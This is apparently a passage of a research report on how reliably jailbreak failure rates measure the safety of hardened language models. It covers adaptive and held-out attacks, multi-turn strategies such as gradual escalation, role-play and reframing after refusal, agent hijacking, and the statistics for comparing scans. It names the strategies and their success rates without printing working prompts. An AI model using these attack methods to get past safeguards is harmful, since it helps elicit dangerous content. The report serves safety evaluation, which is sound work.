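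| Model | WildJailbreak | HarmBench | H-CoT | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safin-1 | 2.10% | 0.25% | 82% | 64.78% |
| Safin-1 with ReSI | 0.35% | 0.25% | 6% | 43.40% |
| Safin-1 with REX | 2.10% | 1.00% | 64% | not reported |
| Safin-1.5 (REX and ReSI) | 1.20% | 1.25% | 14% | 32.08% |

Safin-1.5 did much better than Safin-1 on H-CoT and X-Teaming. Compared with the version of Safin-1 that had only ReSI, it did worse on H-CoT, with seven failures against three, but better on X-Teaming, with failures on 51 goals against 69. The H-CoT prompts influenced the choice of both models, while neither model's search used X-Teaming.

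ReSI can't be credited with the whole improvement, because the H-CoT rate had already dropped from 82% to 64% before ReSI began. X-Teaming wasn't measured at that stage, so REX, the ordinary post-training, and ReSI could each have contributed to the fall in its rate. A model that no longer has certain knowledge may also be unable to give a harmful answer, even when an attack stops it from refusing.

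Another reason for caution is that A3, applied to the same REX model, reached the same rates as ReSI on HarmBench and H-CoT. A3 caused a much larger loss in instruction following, so ReSI's advantage there was in preserving more of the model's usefulness.

Neither version of Safin shows how much a second round of ReSI would add. The search on Safin-1 accepted only one update, and the developers seem to describe a single round for Safin-1.5 too. The HarmBench rate rose slightly, from one failure in 400 for Safin-1 to five for Safin-1.5. That increase could be chance, but an update that greatly improves results on one test may not improve them on every test.

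### Why did the searches stop?

All four ReSI searches ended when no further candidate passed the gate. This could happen because few failures were left, the attack methods no longer found enough new ones, or the gate rejected updates that would have made the model safer. The published results allow some informed guesses about the cause for each model.

| Model | Accepted rounds | H-CoT failures left | Change in compliance with harmless requests | X-Teaming goals still reached |
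|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 2 | 2 of 50 | +2.8 points | 27 of 159 |
| Ministral | 2 | 9 of 50 | −2.8 points | 44 of 159 |
| DeepSeek | 3 | 0 of 50 | +2.0 points | 60 of 159 |
| Safin | 1 | 3 of 50 | −2.8 points | 69 of 159 |

The last column rules out the most reassuring explanation. Every model still had plenty of failures, but the gate didn't measure X-Teaming.

The H-CoT prompts no longer left DeepSeek any room for improvement, and a harder set might have allowed the search to continue. But ReSI ends a search after three rounds by default, so DeepSeek's would have stopped there anyway unless the researchers had raised the limit.

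Ministral and Safin had more room to improve on H-CoT, especially Ministral. But both had lost 2.8 percentage points of compliance with harmless requests, and the gate allows a loss of three points. If the gate's smaller sample showed a similar loss, almost any further increase in refusals would have disqualified a candidate. The gate may therefore have stopped these two searches while working as intended.

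Qwen's case is harder to explain. It had become more willing to answer harmless requests, and two H-CoT failures remained. With so few failures, the safety condition does a poor job of distinguishing candidates that reduce failures from those that don't. If failures were independent, a candidate that lowered the true failure rate from 4% to 3% would show fewer than two failures only about 55% of the time, compared with about 40% for a candidate that changed nothing.

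A shortage of successful attacks could have contributed in every case. ReSI tries a recipe only if its attack method has produced at least 512 successful prompts against the current model, so a method that still succeeded 400 times would drop out of the search. The amount of supervised or reinforcement learning data did shrink between rounds for Qwen and Ministral, but the attack sources and training methods also changed. Knowing how many attacks succeeded in the final, unsuccessful rounds and which conditions the rejected candidates failed would largely settle the question, but Zheng and colleagues don't report either.

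The kinds of attack matter as well as their number. ReSI did not train on X-Teaming's planned conversations, so its search had no direct way to find the failures they exposed. A developer could add X-Teaming to the training attacks and restart the search, and any new updates would show that the earlier search had stopped for lack of suitable attacks. But X-Teaming would no longer be held out, so the developer would need a different attack to measure the remaining failures.

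## Does the measured rate hold against attacks the model was not trained on?

The measured rate usually doesn't hold. A model that resists nearly every prompt in a fixed test often has a much higher failure rate when the attack is new or the attacker can react to its responses. The size of this increase varies so much between models that a low failure rate on familiar attacks doesn't reliably predict it.

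### Fixed, held-out and adaptive tests

A fixed prompt set is good for before-and-after comparisons because every model and checkpoint gets the same prompts. However, the prompts usually come from attacks on other, often older, models, and developers may have trained on them or on similar ones.

Testing whether the improvement carries over to new attacks requires an attack method that supplied none of the training data, not only new harmful goals. The jailbreak experiment in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) used 100 HarmBench requests for training and 100 different ones for testing, all rewritten as jailbreaks in the same format, so it did not test a new attack method.

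An adaptive attack uses the model's responses, or knowledge of its defences, to improve the next attempt. It usually gives the highest failure rate because researchers tailor the search to one model and report the best result.

Held-out attacks can be adaptive or fixed, and some fixed attacks are strong. X-Teaming, the adaptive attack held out for ReSI's models, still reached 31% of goals on average after hardening. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro with requests about weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the model blocked every direct request, but three attacks succeeded 98% to 100% of the time. One was a public attack on the model's predecessor that still worked unchanged. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1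 Pro, another open-weight model, complied with 0.3% of direct requests and with up to 99.4% under a single fixed attack.

The measured failure rate also depends on which models a fixed set of attack prompts was collected from. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute helped analyse a public competition in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. Every one of the 13 models was hijacked at least once. According to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, attacks that worked on the more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but the reverse was not true. A prompt set collected from weak models will therefore tend to understate how often a robust model fails.

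### Cisco's tests of eight open-weight models

Cisco's 2025 study compared fixed single prompts with adaptive conversations on the same models. The single prompts were a random sample from Cisco's private database. For the conversations, Chang and colleagues defined 96 malicious goals and tried five strategies on each: gradual escalation, splitting a request into parts, role-play, ambiguous context, and reframing a request after a refusal. The last column of the table below gives the lowest and highest rates across the five strategies.

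| Model | Single prompts | Conversations | Range across strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large-2 | 21.97% | 92.78% | 89.15–95.00% |
| Llama 3.3-70B-Instruct | 16.70% | 87.02% | 81.82–91.33% |
| Qwen3-32B | 12.70% | 86.18% | 81.75–89.33% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 18.07% | 79.65% | 71.48–86.91% |
| Phi-4 | 6.35% | 54.20% | 49.13–60.71% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 7.42% | 48.36% | 46.34–50.32% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 6.35% | 39.66% | 36.40–43.26% |
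| Gemma-3-1B-IT | 15.33% | 25.86% | 19.80–32.56% |

Cisco describes the increase from single prompts to conversations as two- to tenfold, but these rates give a range of 1.7 to 8.5 times. Phi-4 and GPT-OSS-20B had identical rates on single prompts but differed by more than 14 percentage points in conversations.

The attack strategy affected the failure rate less than the model did, but no strategy was best against every model. Reframing after a refusal was the most successful strategy against Phi-4, GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma, and the least successful against Mistral, Llama and Qwen. A developer who tested Phi-4 only with gradual escalation would have measured a 49% failure rate, eleven percentage points below its rate under reframing.

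Failures also clustered by subject and method of attack. Manipulation, misinformation and malicious code had consistently high success rates, while rates for extracting private information, such as training data, varied more by model. Cisco tested 102 narrower types of threat and suggests starting with the 15 that succeeded most often. Attacks that manipulated the context succeeded 33.7% of the time on Gemma, more than twice its overall rate on single prompts, but only 5.1% of the time on GPT-OSS-20B. Some groups were small. Only 21 prompts per model used what Cisco calls complex jailbreaks, so one more success would raise that rate by almost five percentage points.

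Chang and colleagues attribute the differences between models mainly to their developers' priorities. They infer this from the developers' documents and did not test it. Gemma's low rate in conversations might also partly reflect its size, because a model with only a billion parameters may often fail to write a convincing harmful answer even when it doesn't refuse.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of conversation, because the goals differed and each conversation gave the attacker several chances. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model by 2025, both wrote the attacks and judged the responses. A stronger attacker would probably have succeeded more often, and the judge's errors could have raised or lowered the rates. Cisco reports 499 conversations "across all models", but 499 is more likely the number per model. A total of 499 would mean about a dozen conversations per strategy and model, and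 Mistral's rate of 94.78% for one strategy requires at least 115.

### The same model alone and inside an agent

A hardened model may face new conditions even when the attack is familiar. In *Mind the Gap*, Wicaksono, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-OSS-20B alone and then as part of an agent that analysed sales for an online shop.

The test used the 38 harmful goals that the target model refused when asked directly, out of 50 drawn at random from HarmBench. An attacking model then revised each request up to four times in response to the target model's answers. It succeeded on 15 of the 38 goals, or 39.47%. An attack counted as a success only if the judge, GPT-4o-mini, gave the response the maximum harm score. Nine of the successful attacks used role-play and six appealed to authority.

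By design, the rate for direct requests on these 38 goals was zero, so the whole 39.47% came from adaptation. Counting the model's direct answers to the other 12 goals as failures would raise the total to 27 of 50 goals, or 54%. However, the researchers set the model to low reasoning effort, which they say may weaken its defences. The closeness of the 39.47% to Cisco's 39.66% for the same model is a coincidence, since the goals, attacks and judges were all different.

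The agent system had six cooperating agents, and the researchers recorded 29 points at which an agent called the model. They inserted the 15 successful prompts at each point. On average, the prompts worked 57% of the time as user messages and 40% of the time as tool output. The success rate ranged from 13% to 87% across the points.

The researchers selected these prompts because each had worked once on the model alone. Some would probably have failed on a second try even without an agent, so the baseline for the 57% is probably below 100%. Successful prompts developed inside the agent lost 50% to 80% of their effectiveness when the researchers resent them at the same point.

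The same problem affects the study's claim that some weaknesses exist only inside an agent. Wicaksono and colleagues took 15 of the 23 goals that had resisted the attack on the model alone and attacked them again at all 29 points. The average success rate was 46% at points that involved a tool call and 37% elsewhere. These rates are high for goals on which the first attack had failed. However, the agent attack allowed five revisions instead of four, and another run against the model alone might have reached some of the same goals. The agent's context probably did make the model more vulnerable, but measuring by how much would require repeating the attack on the model alone.

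### Evaluations by government institutes

In July 2026, CAISI published *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, a test of what it considered probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. The test included both fixed and adaptive attempts to hijack an agent. For the fixed attempts, CAISI used separate development cases to choose the most effective of 31 public attacks for each model, task and route of attack. None of the selected attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

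CAISI then used an automated system to search for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds than the other open-weight models, but fewer than the closed US models. The adaptive test covered only one task and one attack route, so it gives a rough ranking, not a general failure rate. The closed models also ran with their developers' additional safeguards, while CAISI tested GLM-5.2 as someone who downloaded the weights would run it.

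GLM-5.2's refusals depended heavily on how openly a request stated its purpose. CAISI wrote 30 cyber requests with a clearly malicious or unauthorised aim, and the model refused most of them, even under the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. Those jailbreaks often made its responses less detailed. But in sessions of up to 300 turns, the model never refused any of ten tasks that involved developing working exploits for known software flaws.

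The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the same gap in another open-weight model. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploit development or an attack on a simulated company network, and it completed the whole 32-step attack in one of ten attempts. People can disagree about whether this compliance is a failure, because defenders also write exploits to test their own systems. Either way, a scan made up only of openly malicious requests would not detect it.

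Some earlier models did worse. In September 2025 CAISI reported that DeepSeek's R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, while US reference models answered 8%. R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models CAISI tested. Agents built on it were 12 times as likely to follow an attacker's instructions as agents built on leading US models.

Sophisticated attackers still succeed about half the time when they have ten attempts, according to an update to the International AI Safety Report (2025). If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, the success rate per attempt would be about 7%, which could look reassuring in a scan.

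### What does safety training teach?

A hardened model might have learned to refuse prompts that resemble the attacks in its training data, or it might have become better at recognising harmful requests however an attacker words them.

If the model mostly learned patterns in the training attacks, its failure rate should fall sharply on those attacks but much less on new methods, and it should refuse harmless prompts written in the style of an attack. If it learned to recognise harm, training on one kind of attack should also protect it against others, and it should still answer those harmless prompts.

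*AttentionSwitch* (2026) provides good evidence that a defence can recognise attacks it was not trained on. The defence adjusts selected attention heads, the parts of a model that control which earlier words influence the next one. A version trained only on plainly worded harmful requests, with no jailbreaks, rejected 96.44% of attacks on average. A version trained on plain requests and two families of jailbreaks rejected 96.58%. Over-refusal was about 10% for both. Versions trained on just one of the jailbreak families rejected 97.18% or 98.32%, depending on the family.

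These averages could hide a type of attack that still works well. The method may also strengthen an ability the model already had, so the result may not apply to ordinary fine-tuning, which can change far more of the model.

Several results from hardening cycles look more like pattern learning than general learning. After training on attacks alone, Llama-3-8B refused most harmless prompts that resembled attacks. *CHASE* reduced failures on attacks outside its training data, which suggests some general learning, but left the model worse at refusing translated requests. Meta-SecAlign helped Qwen resist fixed injections but did little against a newly trained attacker.

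The FAR.AI results suggest that recognising harm isn't enough for a model to resist attacks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3.1 Pro refused almost every direct request, so they could evidently recognise the harm, but the attacks still got answers to nearly all of the requests. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* describes jailbreaking as a change in wording that changes the response while the harmful intent stays the same. A model could therefore have a fairly general idea of harm but apply it only when a prompt looks enough like those it learned to refuse. This seems to fit the mixed evidence better than either explanation alone.

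A more direct test would be to train one copy of a model to refuse a single family of attacks and another to refuse plain harmful requests, with matching harmless examples for both, then test both on a different family of attacks and on harmless prompts in the same style. If the copy trained on attacks did no better than the other, the attack data taught it little that carried over. If both copies resisted the new attacks and answered the harmless prompts, that would be strong evidence that they recognize harmful requests in general.

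### Can a rare behaviour always be prompted?

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue that training cannot make a model safe against every prompt if it only makes a harmful behaviour rare. Their proof treats the model's probability distribution over text, $P$, as a mixture of a badly behaved part $P_-$ and a well-behaved part $P_+$:

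$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha)P_+$$

The weight $\alpha$ is the share of the badly behaved part before anyone enters a prompt. The argument needs three premises.

- The weight $\alpha$ is greater than zero, however small.
- The two parts remain distinguishable. On average, each sentence drawn from $P_-$ makes the text more likely to have come from $P_-$ than from $P_+$, by a factor of at least $e^\beta$.
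- The badly behaved part stays bad whatever the prompt. On a scale from −1 (worst) to +1 (best), its average score is never above some negative number $\gamma$.

A prompt made of sentences typical of $P_-$ then works like accumulating evidence. Each sentence multiplies the odds in favour of the badly behaved part, so its small initial weight soon stops mattering. Wolf and colleagues prove that some prompt brings the model's average score to within $\epsilon$ of $\gamma$ or lower, with a length in sentences of

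$$n = \frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

Experiments on Llama models suggest that $\log(1/\alpha)$ could be between 18 and 30 and $\beta$ between 5 and 20. With $\log(1/\alpha) = 18$, $\beta = 5$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the formula gives a prompt length of a little over four sentences, even though $\alpha$ is only about one in 66 million. If training made the badly behaved part a thousand times rarer, the prompt would need only 1.4 more sentences.

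Safety training might help the attacker in one respect. In the experiments, $\beta$ was about five times as large in the chat model as in the model before safety training. Wolf and colleagues therefore conjecture that training may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out.

The theorem also has a version for conversations, in which the attacker needs more text because the model's refusals push it back towards good behaviour. This doesn't necessarily contradict Cisco's results, where conversations worked much better than single prompts, because the theorem gives a length that is sufficient for one way of building prompts, and shorter prompts may also work. It also doesn't cover the advantage of changing strategy after a refusal.

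The proof's premises are open to question. Any distribution can be split into two parts, but nobody can extract the true badly behaved part, $P_-$, from a real model or check that it stays bad after every prompt. In their experiments, Wolf and colleagues used a copy of the model fine-tuned to misbehave as a substitute for $P_-$. Prompting the original model with the copy's text made it behave the same way within a few sentences, but the behaviours were traits such as agreeableness and opposition to immigration, not help with dangerous tasks. The proof also covers only the next sentence, while an attacker usually needs a long and correct answer.

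A more practical objection is that the theorem doesn't give a failure rate, or the effort required, for an attacker who lacks access to $P_-$. The weight $\alpha$ describes the model without a prompt, so a developer can't replace it with the residual failure rate from a scan. Someone who has the model's weights could train a badly behaved copy to produce the prompts, but would then have little reason to attack the original. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) says that its own impossibility theorem similarly doesn't show attackers how to construct a working prompt, and that updating a model's defences against newly discovered attacks may still be effective.

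*Mission Impossible* (2024) comes closer to estimating the effort an attack takes. If a prompt produces a harmful response with probability $p$, an attacker who keeps sending it needs $1/p$ attempts on average, or 100 at a rate of 1%. Making the response a thousand times rarer multiplies that number by a thousand, whereas in Wolf's formula it adds only a sentence or two to the prompt. Rarity therefore protects more against an attacker who can only repeat a prompt than against one who can find text that makes the response more likely.

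UK AISI measures how long its experts need to break a model. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that they succeeded against every leading model, as Wolf's conclusion would suggest, but that the time needed for some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. Open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Breaking a model took about 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content.

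Once someone publishes the first working attack on an open-weight model, the time it took to find that attack no longer protects users. FAR.AI needed about 15 minutes to apply an old public attack to DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

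## How precise is a measured rate, and when can two scans be compared?

Every scan uses a limited number of prompts, and a different sample of prompts or responses would give a somewhat different failure rate. A confidence interval shows how large that difference could plausibly be. It covers only this sampling variation, not errors from a judge that is biased in one direction or an attack that is too weak.

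### From a count to an interval

The simplest model treats each prompt as an independent trial with the same true failure rate $\theta$. The number of failures $X$ in $n$ trials then follows the binomial distribution:

$$P(X=x)=\binom{n}{x}\theta^x(1-\theta)^{n-x}$$

The scan gives an observed rate $\hat p = x/n$, and the developer wants a range of plausible values for $\theta$. A 95% method should produce a range that contains the true rate in 95% of repeated scans. The most familiar one, the normal interval, is

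$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

The square root is the standard error, which is how much the observed rate typically varies from scan to scan. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this interval for language-model tests, and it works well when a test has plenty of both passes and failures. After hardening, there may be very few failures. If there are none, the interval has zero width, even though the scan hasn't proved that the model never fails. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports simulated tests with known true rates. With 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true rate 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time.

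They recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. Wilson's method considers every possible true rate $\theta$ and keeps those within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, with the standard error calculated from $\theta$ instead of $\hat p$. With $z = 1.96$, this gives

$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}} \pm \frac{z}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}$$

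The 95% Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. It excludes a value of $\theta$ if, at that value, the probability of a count as low as the observed one or lower is below 2.5%, or if the probability of a count as high or higher is below 2.5%. It contains the true rate at least 95% of the time but is often wider than necessary.

The table shows all three methods applied to Qwen after ReSI. Zheng and colleagues list the size of each test, and each percentage they report corresponds to a whole number of failures.

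| Test | Failures | Observed rate | Normal | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 9 of 2,000 | 0.45% | 0.16% to 0.74% | 0.24% to 0.85% | 0.21% to 0.85% |
| HarmBench | 0 of 400 | 0% | 0% to 0% | 0% to 0.95% | 0% to 0.92% |
| H-CoT | 2 of 50 | 4% | −1.4% to 9.4% | 1.1% to 13.5% | 0.5% to 13.7% |
| X-Teaming | 27 of 159 | 17.0% | 11.1% to 22.8% | 11.9% to 23.6% | 11.5% to 23.7% |

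The published X-Teaming rate of 16.98% has two decimal places, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 24%. The data are sufficient to distinguish Qwen's failure rate from that of Safin, whose 69 failures give a Wilson interval of 36% to 51%. We can't tell whether Safin is worse than DeepSeek, which had 60 failures, because the difference of 5.7 percentage points has a 95% interval from about −5 to +16 if we treat the two tests as independent.

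These intervals also describe one trained copy of each model, and repeating the whole hardening process would produce a different one.

### What zero failures can show

If the true failure rate is $\theta$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-\theta)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-\theta)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \theta = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

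The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For Qwen's clean HarmBench result, the bound is 3/400, or 0.75%. The upper limits in the table are slightly higher because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error at each end.

If a model doesn't fail on any of 50 test prompts, its failure rate could still be as high as 6%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. (The next section covers how to estimate much rarer failures.) These bounds apply only to prompts like those in the test, so DeepSeek's clean H-CoT result doesn't bound its failure rate under X-Teaming.

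### Prompts built from the same template

Scanners often make prompts by inserting many harmful requests into a few templates, such as a role-play story. If a template gets past a model's defences with one request, it will probably work with many others, so prompts that share a template aren't independent trials.

Suppose a scan combines each of 20 templates with 20 requests, and the model fails on 12 of the 400 prompts, or 3%. If the prompts were independent, the Wilson interval would be 1.7% to 5.2%. But if all 12 failures came from one template, the scan has found one weak template out of 20, and a different set of templates could easily have included none or three.

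Miller recommends a clustered standard error for data like this. In a slightly simplified form, it is

$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c\Big(\sum_{i \in c}(s_i-\bar s)\Big)^2}$$

Here $s_i$ is 1 if prompt $i$ produced a failure and 0 otherwise, $\bar s$ is the overall failure rate, and $c$ runs over the templates. The formula adds up the deviations within each template before squaring them, so failures concentrated in one template raise the standard error much more than failures spread across templates. In the example, the standard error rises from 0.85 to 2.9 percentage points, which makes the 400 prompts about as informative as 34 independent ones.

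Miller found that clustering roughly tripled the standard error on a reading test with several questions about each passage. It nearly doubled it on a set of maths problems translated into several languages, but added only 10% on another reading test.

Another remedy is to resample the data at random many times, drawing whole groups of related prompts instead of single prompts, and recalculate the rate each time. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this with paraphrases of the same question as a group. It also cites a finding that the standard errors reported for typical language-model tests are 40% to 60% too small. In the template example, more than a third of such resamples would leave out the weak template and so contain no failures.

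None of this fully makes up for having few templates. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, even intervals based on clustered standard errors were too narrow for small datasets, and only a Bayesian model of the groups gave reliable ones. The clustered standard error is also zero when a scan finds no failures. The cautious approach in that case is to count templates instead of prompts, which raises the upper bound from 0.75% (3/400) to 15% (3/20). Adding templates therefore improves such a scan much more than adding requests to existing templates.

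Repeated responses to one prompt raise the same problem. Miller works through an example in which the prompts' failure probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Five responses to each of 100 prompts then give the same precision as about 214 independent responses. Even an unlimited number of responses to those 100 prompts would give only the precision of 300, because the prompts themselves would still be a random sample.

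### Before and after on the same prompts

When a developer uses the same prompts to scan a model before and after hardening, some prompts are more likely than others to make both versions fail. Comparing the results prompt by prompt removes much of this variation. In an invented example, the failure rate falls from 9% (36 of 400 prompts) before hardening to 5.5% (22 of 400) after.

| | Passes after hardening | Fails after hardening | Total |
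|---|---|---|---|
| Passed before | 356 | 8 | 364 |
| Failed before | 22 | 14 | 36 |
| Total | 378 | 22 | 400 |

Hardening fixed 22 failures, but the model now fails on 8 prompts that it used to pass. McNemar's test uses only these 30 prompts, because the other 370 had the same result both times and don't help show which version is better. If hardening had made no overall difference, each of the 30 changes would have been equally likely to go either way, and the chance of a split at least as uneven as 22 to 8 would be 1.6%. The improvement is therefore probably real.

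The 95% interval for the improvement is 0.8 to 6.2 percentage points. Treating the scans as independent would have given −0.1 to 7.1 points, which includes zero.

The two failure rates aren't enough to calculate the paired result. The same fall from 36 failures to 22 could come from 14 fixes and no new failures, and a split that uneven would occur by chance about 1 time in 8,000. It could also come from 36 fixes and 22 new failures, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 9% of the time. In the second case, none of the current failures would have appeared in the first scan. A developer should therefore publish the result for every prompt, or at least the four counts.

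The overall result is good, but the eight new failures need a closer look because some could be harm from the training and others could be chance. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of running the same Llama model twice on about 25,000 test questions. The score changed on 1.3% of them, even though the model always chose its most likely next word. Small rounding differences can change an answer. With different hardware or software, the share rose to between 2.4% and 2.8%. If safety scans behaved similarly, 5 to 11 of the 400 prompts would change without any training, about half of them for the worse. Scanning the original model twice would show how much noise to expect.

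Kübler and colleagues suggest saving time by dropping questions whose results are unlikely to change. This makes sense for the compressed versions of one model that they studied, but it is risky after safety training. A new weakness would appear on prompts that the old model always passed, and dropping those prompts would also change the failure rate.

A model can also get worse on one probe while improving overall. Checking 100 probes separately at the 5% level would flag about five even if nothing had changed. Kübler and colleagues deal with this by comparing the largest standardised drop on any one test with a simulation of how large the biggest drop would usually be if there were no real change.

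McNemar's test needs one result per prompt. When a scan draws several responses to each prompt, the developer can instead calculate each prompt's failure rate before and after and analyse the differences. The extra responses make the comparison more precise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that, on a coding test with 164 questions, averaging repeated answers cut the standard error of a paired comparison from about 4 percentage points to between 1 and 2. If the prompts share templates, the differences also need a clustered standard error.

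### The best of many candidates

A hardening cycle often produces many candidate models and keeps the one with the fewest failures on a validation set, the prompts used to choose between candidates. That model likely did best partly because it is safer and partly by chance. The effect of chance won't carry over to new prompts, so the model's failure rate on the validation set will tend to be lower than its true failure rate.

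ReSI's default settings allow up to 16 full-scale candidates in a round and test them on 128 WildJailbreak requests. If all 16 had a true failure rate of 5%, each would fail on about six requests on average. If their results were also independent, the best one would have an even chance of failing on two or fewer. The developer would then report a failure rate of 1.6% or less for a model whose true rate is 5%. In practice, the candidates face the same requests and may come from similar training, so their results are related and the bias should be smaller.

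If the developer reuses the validation set in later rounds, chance can affect the choice more often. The developer may also adjust training in response to the scores, which gradually fits the model to those prompts.

A test set avoids the problem if it plays no part in training or model selection. The ordinary confidence interval then applies, because the developer chose the model before using the test set. But if the developer dislikes the result, trains again and retests on the same prompts, those prompts have become another validation set.

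ReSI reports one result from separate test requests and another from the same prompts used for selection. In its second round, Qwen's chosen version failed on none of the 128 validation requests, and the final model failed on 9 of 2,000 separate test requests. This difference isn't evidence of selection bias, because 128 requests are too few to measure so low a rate. A model with a true failure rate of 0.45% would pass all of them more than half the time. The H-CoT result is more doubtful, because its prompts were also used for selection. The chosen version failed on two of them and the rejected version on four. Even if those four included both of the chosen version's failures, McNemar's test would give a p-value of 0.5.

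### How many attempts does the attacker get?

Two rates that measure different things aren't comparable, even with confidence intervals. A common difference is the number of attempts. The table applies the earlier formula, $1-(1-p)^K$, to an attack that succeeds on 1% of attempts.

| Independent attempts at 1% each | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 50 | 39% |
| 100 | 63% |
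| 392 | 98% |

The last row gives the budget of the attack favoured in a comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues criticise. That attack drew eight responses at each of 49 sampling settings, or 392 in total. The other attack improved a prompt over 500 steps, but the researchers tested only the final version, once. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer comparison would have tested 392 of the 500 versions and counted a success if any of them worked.

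They also checked whether the sampling settings made the model less safe. They gave a Llama 2 model 100 harmful prompts and drew 49 responses to each at every setting. The success rate for a single response stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures (temperature controls how random the output is), but the share of prompts with at least one success rose steadily with temperature. The average hardly changed because more randomness made some prompts less likely to succeed while giving a small chance to others that had almost never worked.

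Repeating a request can be enough to reveal failures that a single try misses. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent a Llama 2 model 50 harmful requests without any attack. Their main judge counted no failures when they sent each request once. When they sent each one 100 times at an ordinary temperature, it counted at least one failure on half of the requests, and an informal check by hand put the figure at 42%. These results are compatible because no failures in 50 attempts is consistent with a per-attempt failure rate of up to 6%.

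Changing the number of attempts each attack gets can also reverse their ranking. In another test, an attack that rewrites the request succeeded on 64% of goals with five separate searches of up to five rounds each, while an attack that uses a fictional story succeeded on 32% with one response. When Nguyen and colleagues cut the rewriting attack to one search and gave the story attack five responses, the rates were 16% and 66% respectively. Neither comparison shows which attack is better in general. A curve of success against the number of attempts would be more useful than a single rate.

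A measured rate also depends on how repeated attempts are combined. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) propose counting a prompt as a success only if it passes all of several checks. Going from one check to ten lowered the measured rates by 12 to 24 points, although their test had only ten prompts. A prompt that works half the time has a 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries, but only a 0.1% chance of succeeding in all ten. Requiring consistency makes sense for finding attacks that others can reproduce, but someone who has downloaded a model may need only one harmful answer.

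### When can two rates be compared?

In a 2025 NeurIPS position paper, Chouldechova and colleagues set out two conditions that together make attack success rates comparable. They call these conditions conceptual coherence and measurement validity.

Conceptual coherence means the two underlying quantities are worth comparing. The paper's analogy is a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. More patients would make both figures more precise, but the comparison would still be meaningless. The same is true when one scan allows 392 attempts and another allows one.

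Attack success rates also depend on how the tester chose the attack. The tester may use one template for every goal or pick the best template for each. They may measure the attack on the same goals used to develop it, which favours the attack, or on new ones. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that even the best version of an attack fails on some prompts that succeed with other versions. A developer who fixes only the failures found with the best version may therefore leave others in place.

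A scan has measurement validity if it measures what it is supposed to measure. The prompts have to represent the harmful goals of interest, and the judge has to apply the intended standard. Because a judge's error rates can differ between models, Chouldechova and colleagues recommend checking the judge separately on each model and attack. They also warn against comparing failure rates across kinds of harm when the prompts differ in difficulty. A higher failure rate on adult content than on hate speech may only mean that the adult-content prompts were easier to answer or less clearly harmful.

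Using the same procedure twice doesn't guarantee a valid comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a developer who unknowingly trains a new version of a system on the benchmark used to test it. Hardening is especially prone to this problem because the first scan supplies the training data.

To meet these conditions, a scan report has to define a failure, state where the harmful goals came from and describe what the attacker knows and may do. It should state how many attempts the tester made at each goal, how the tester combined them, and whether the attack or the model was developed on those goals. It also needs the judge's error rates on each model. An interval is useful only if the report gives the number of independent prompts or templates behind it.

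ReSI's X-Teaming rates before and after hardening meet most of these requirements, because the goals, attack limits and judge were the same. The main gap is that Zheng and colleagues don't report the judge's error rates for each version. Their comparison with Claude Opus 5 is less closely matched, since that model ran with its provider's default sampling settings. Qwen's 17% isn't comparable with the 14% that Morasso and colleagues found for another hardened Qwen model, because the goals, attackers and budgets were different.

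Not every scan needs to meet these standards. Chouldechova and colleagues accept that testing can be valuable just for finding examples of failure. One confirmed harmful response proves that a weakness exists, whatever the sample size. The standards matter when a developer claims that one model is safer than another or that hardening worked.

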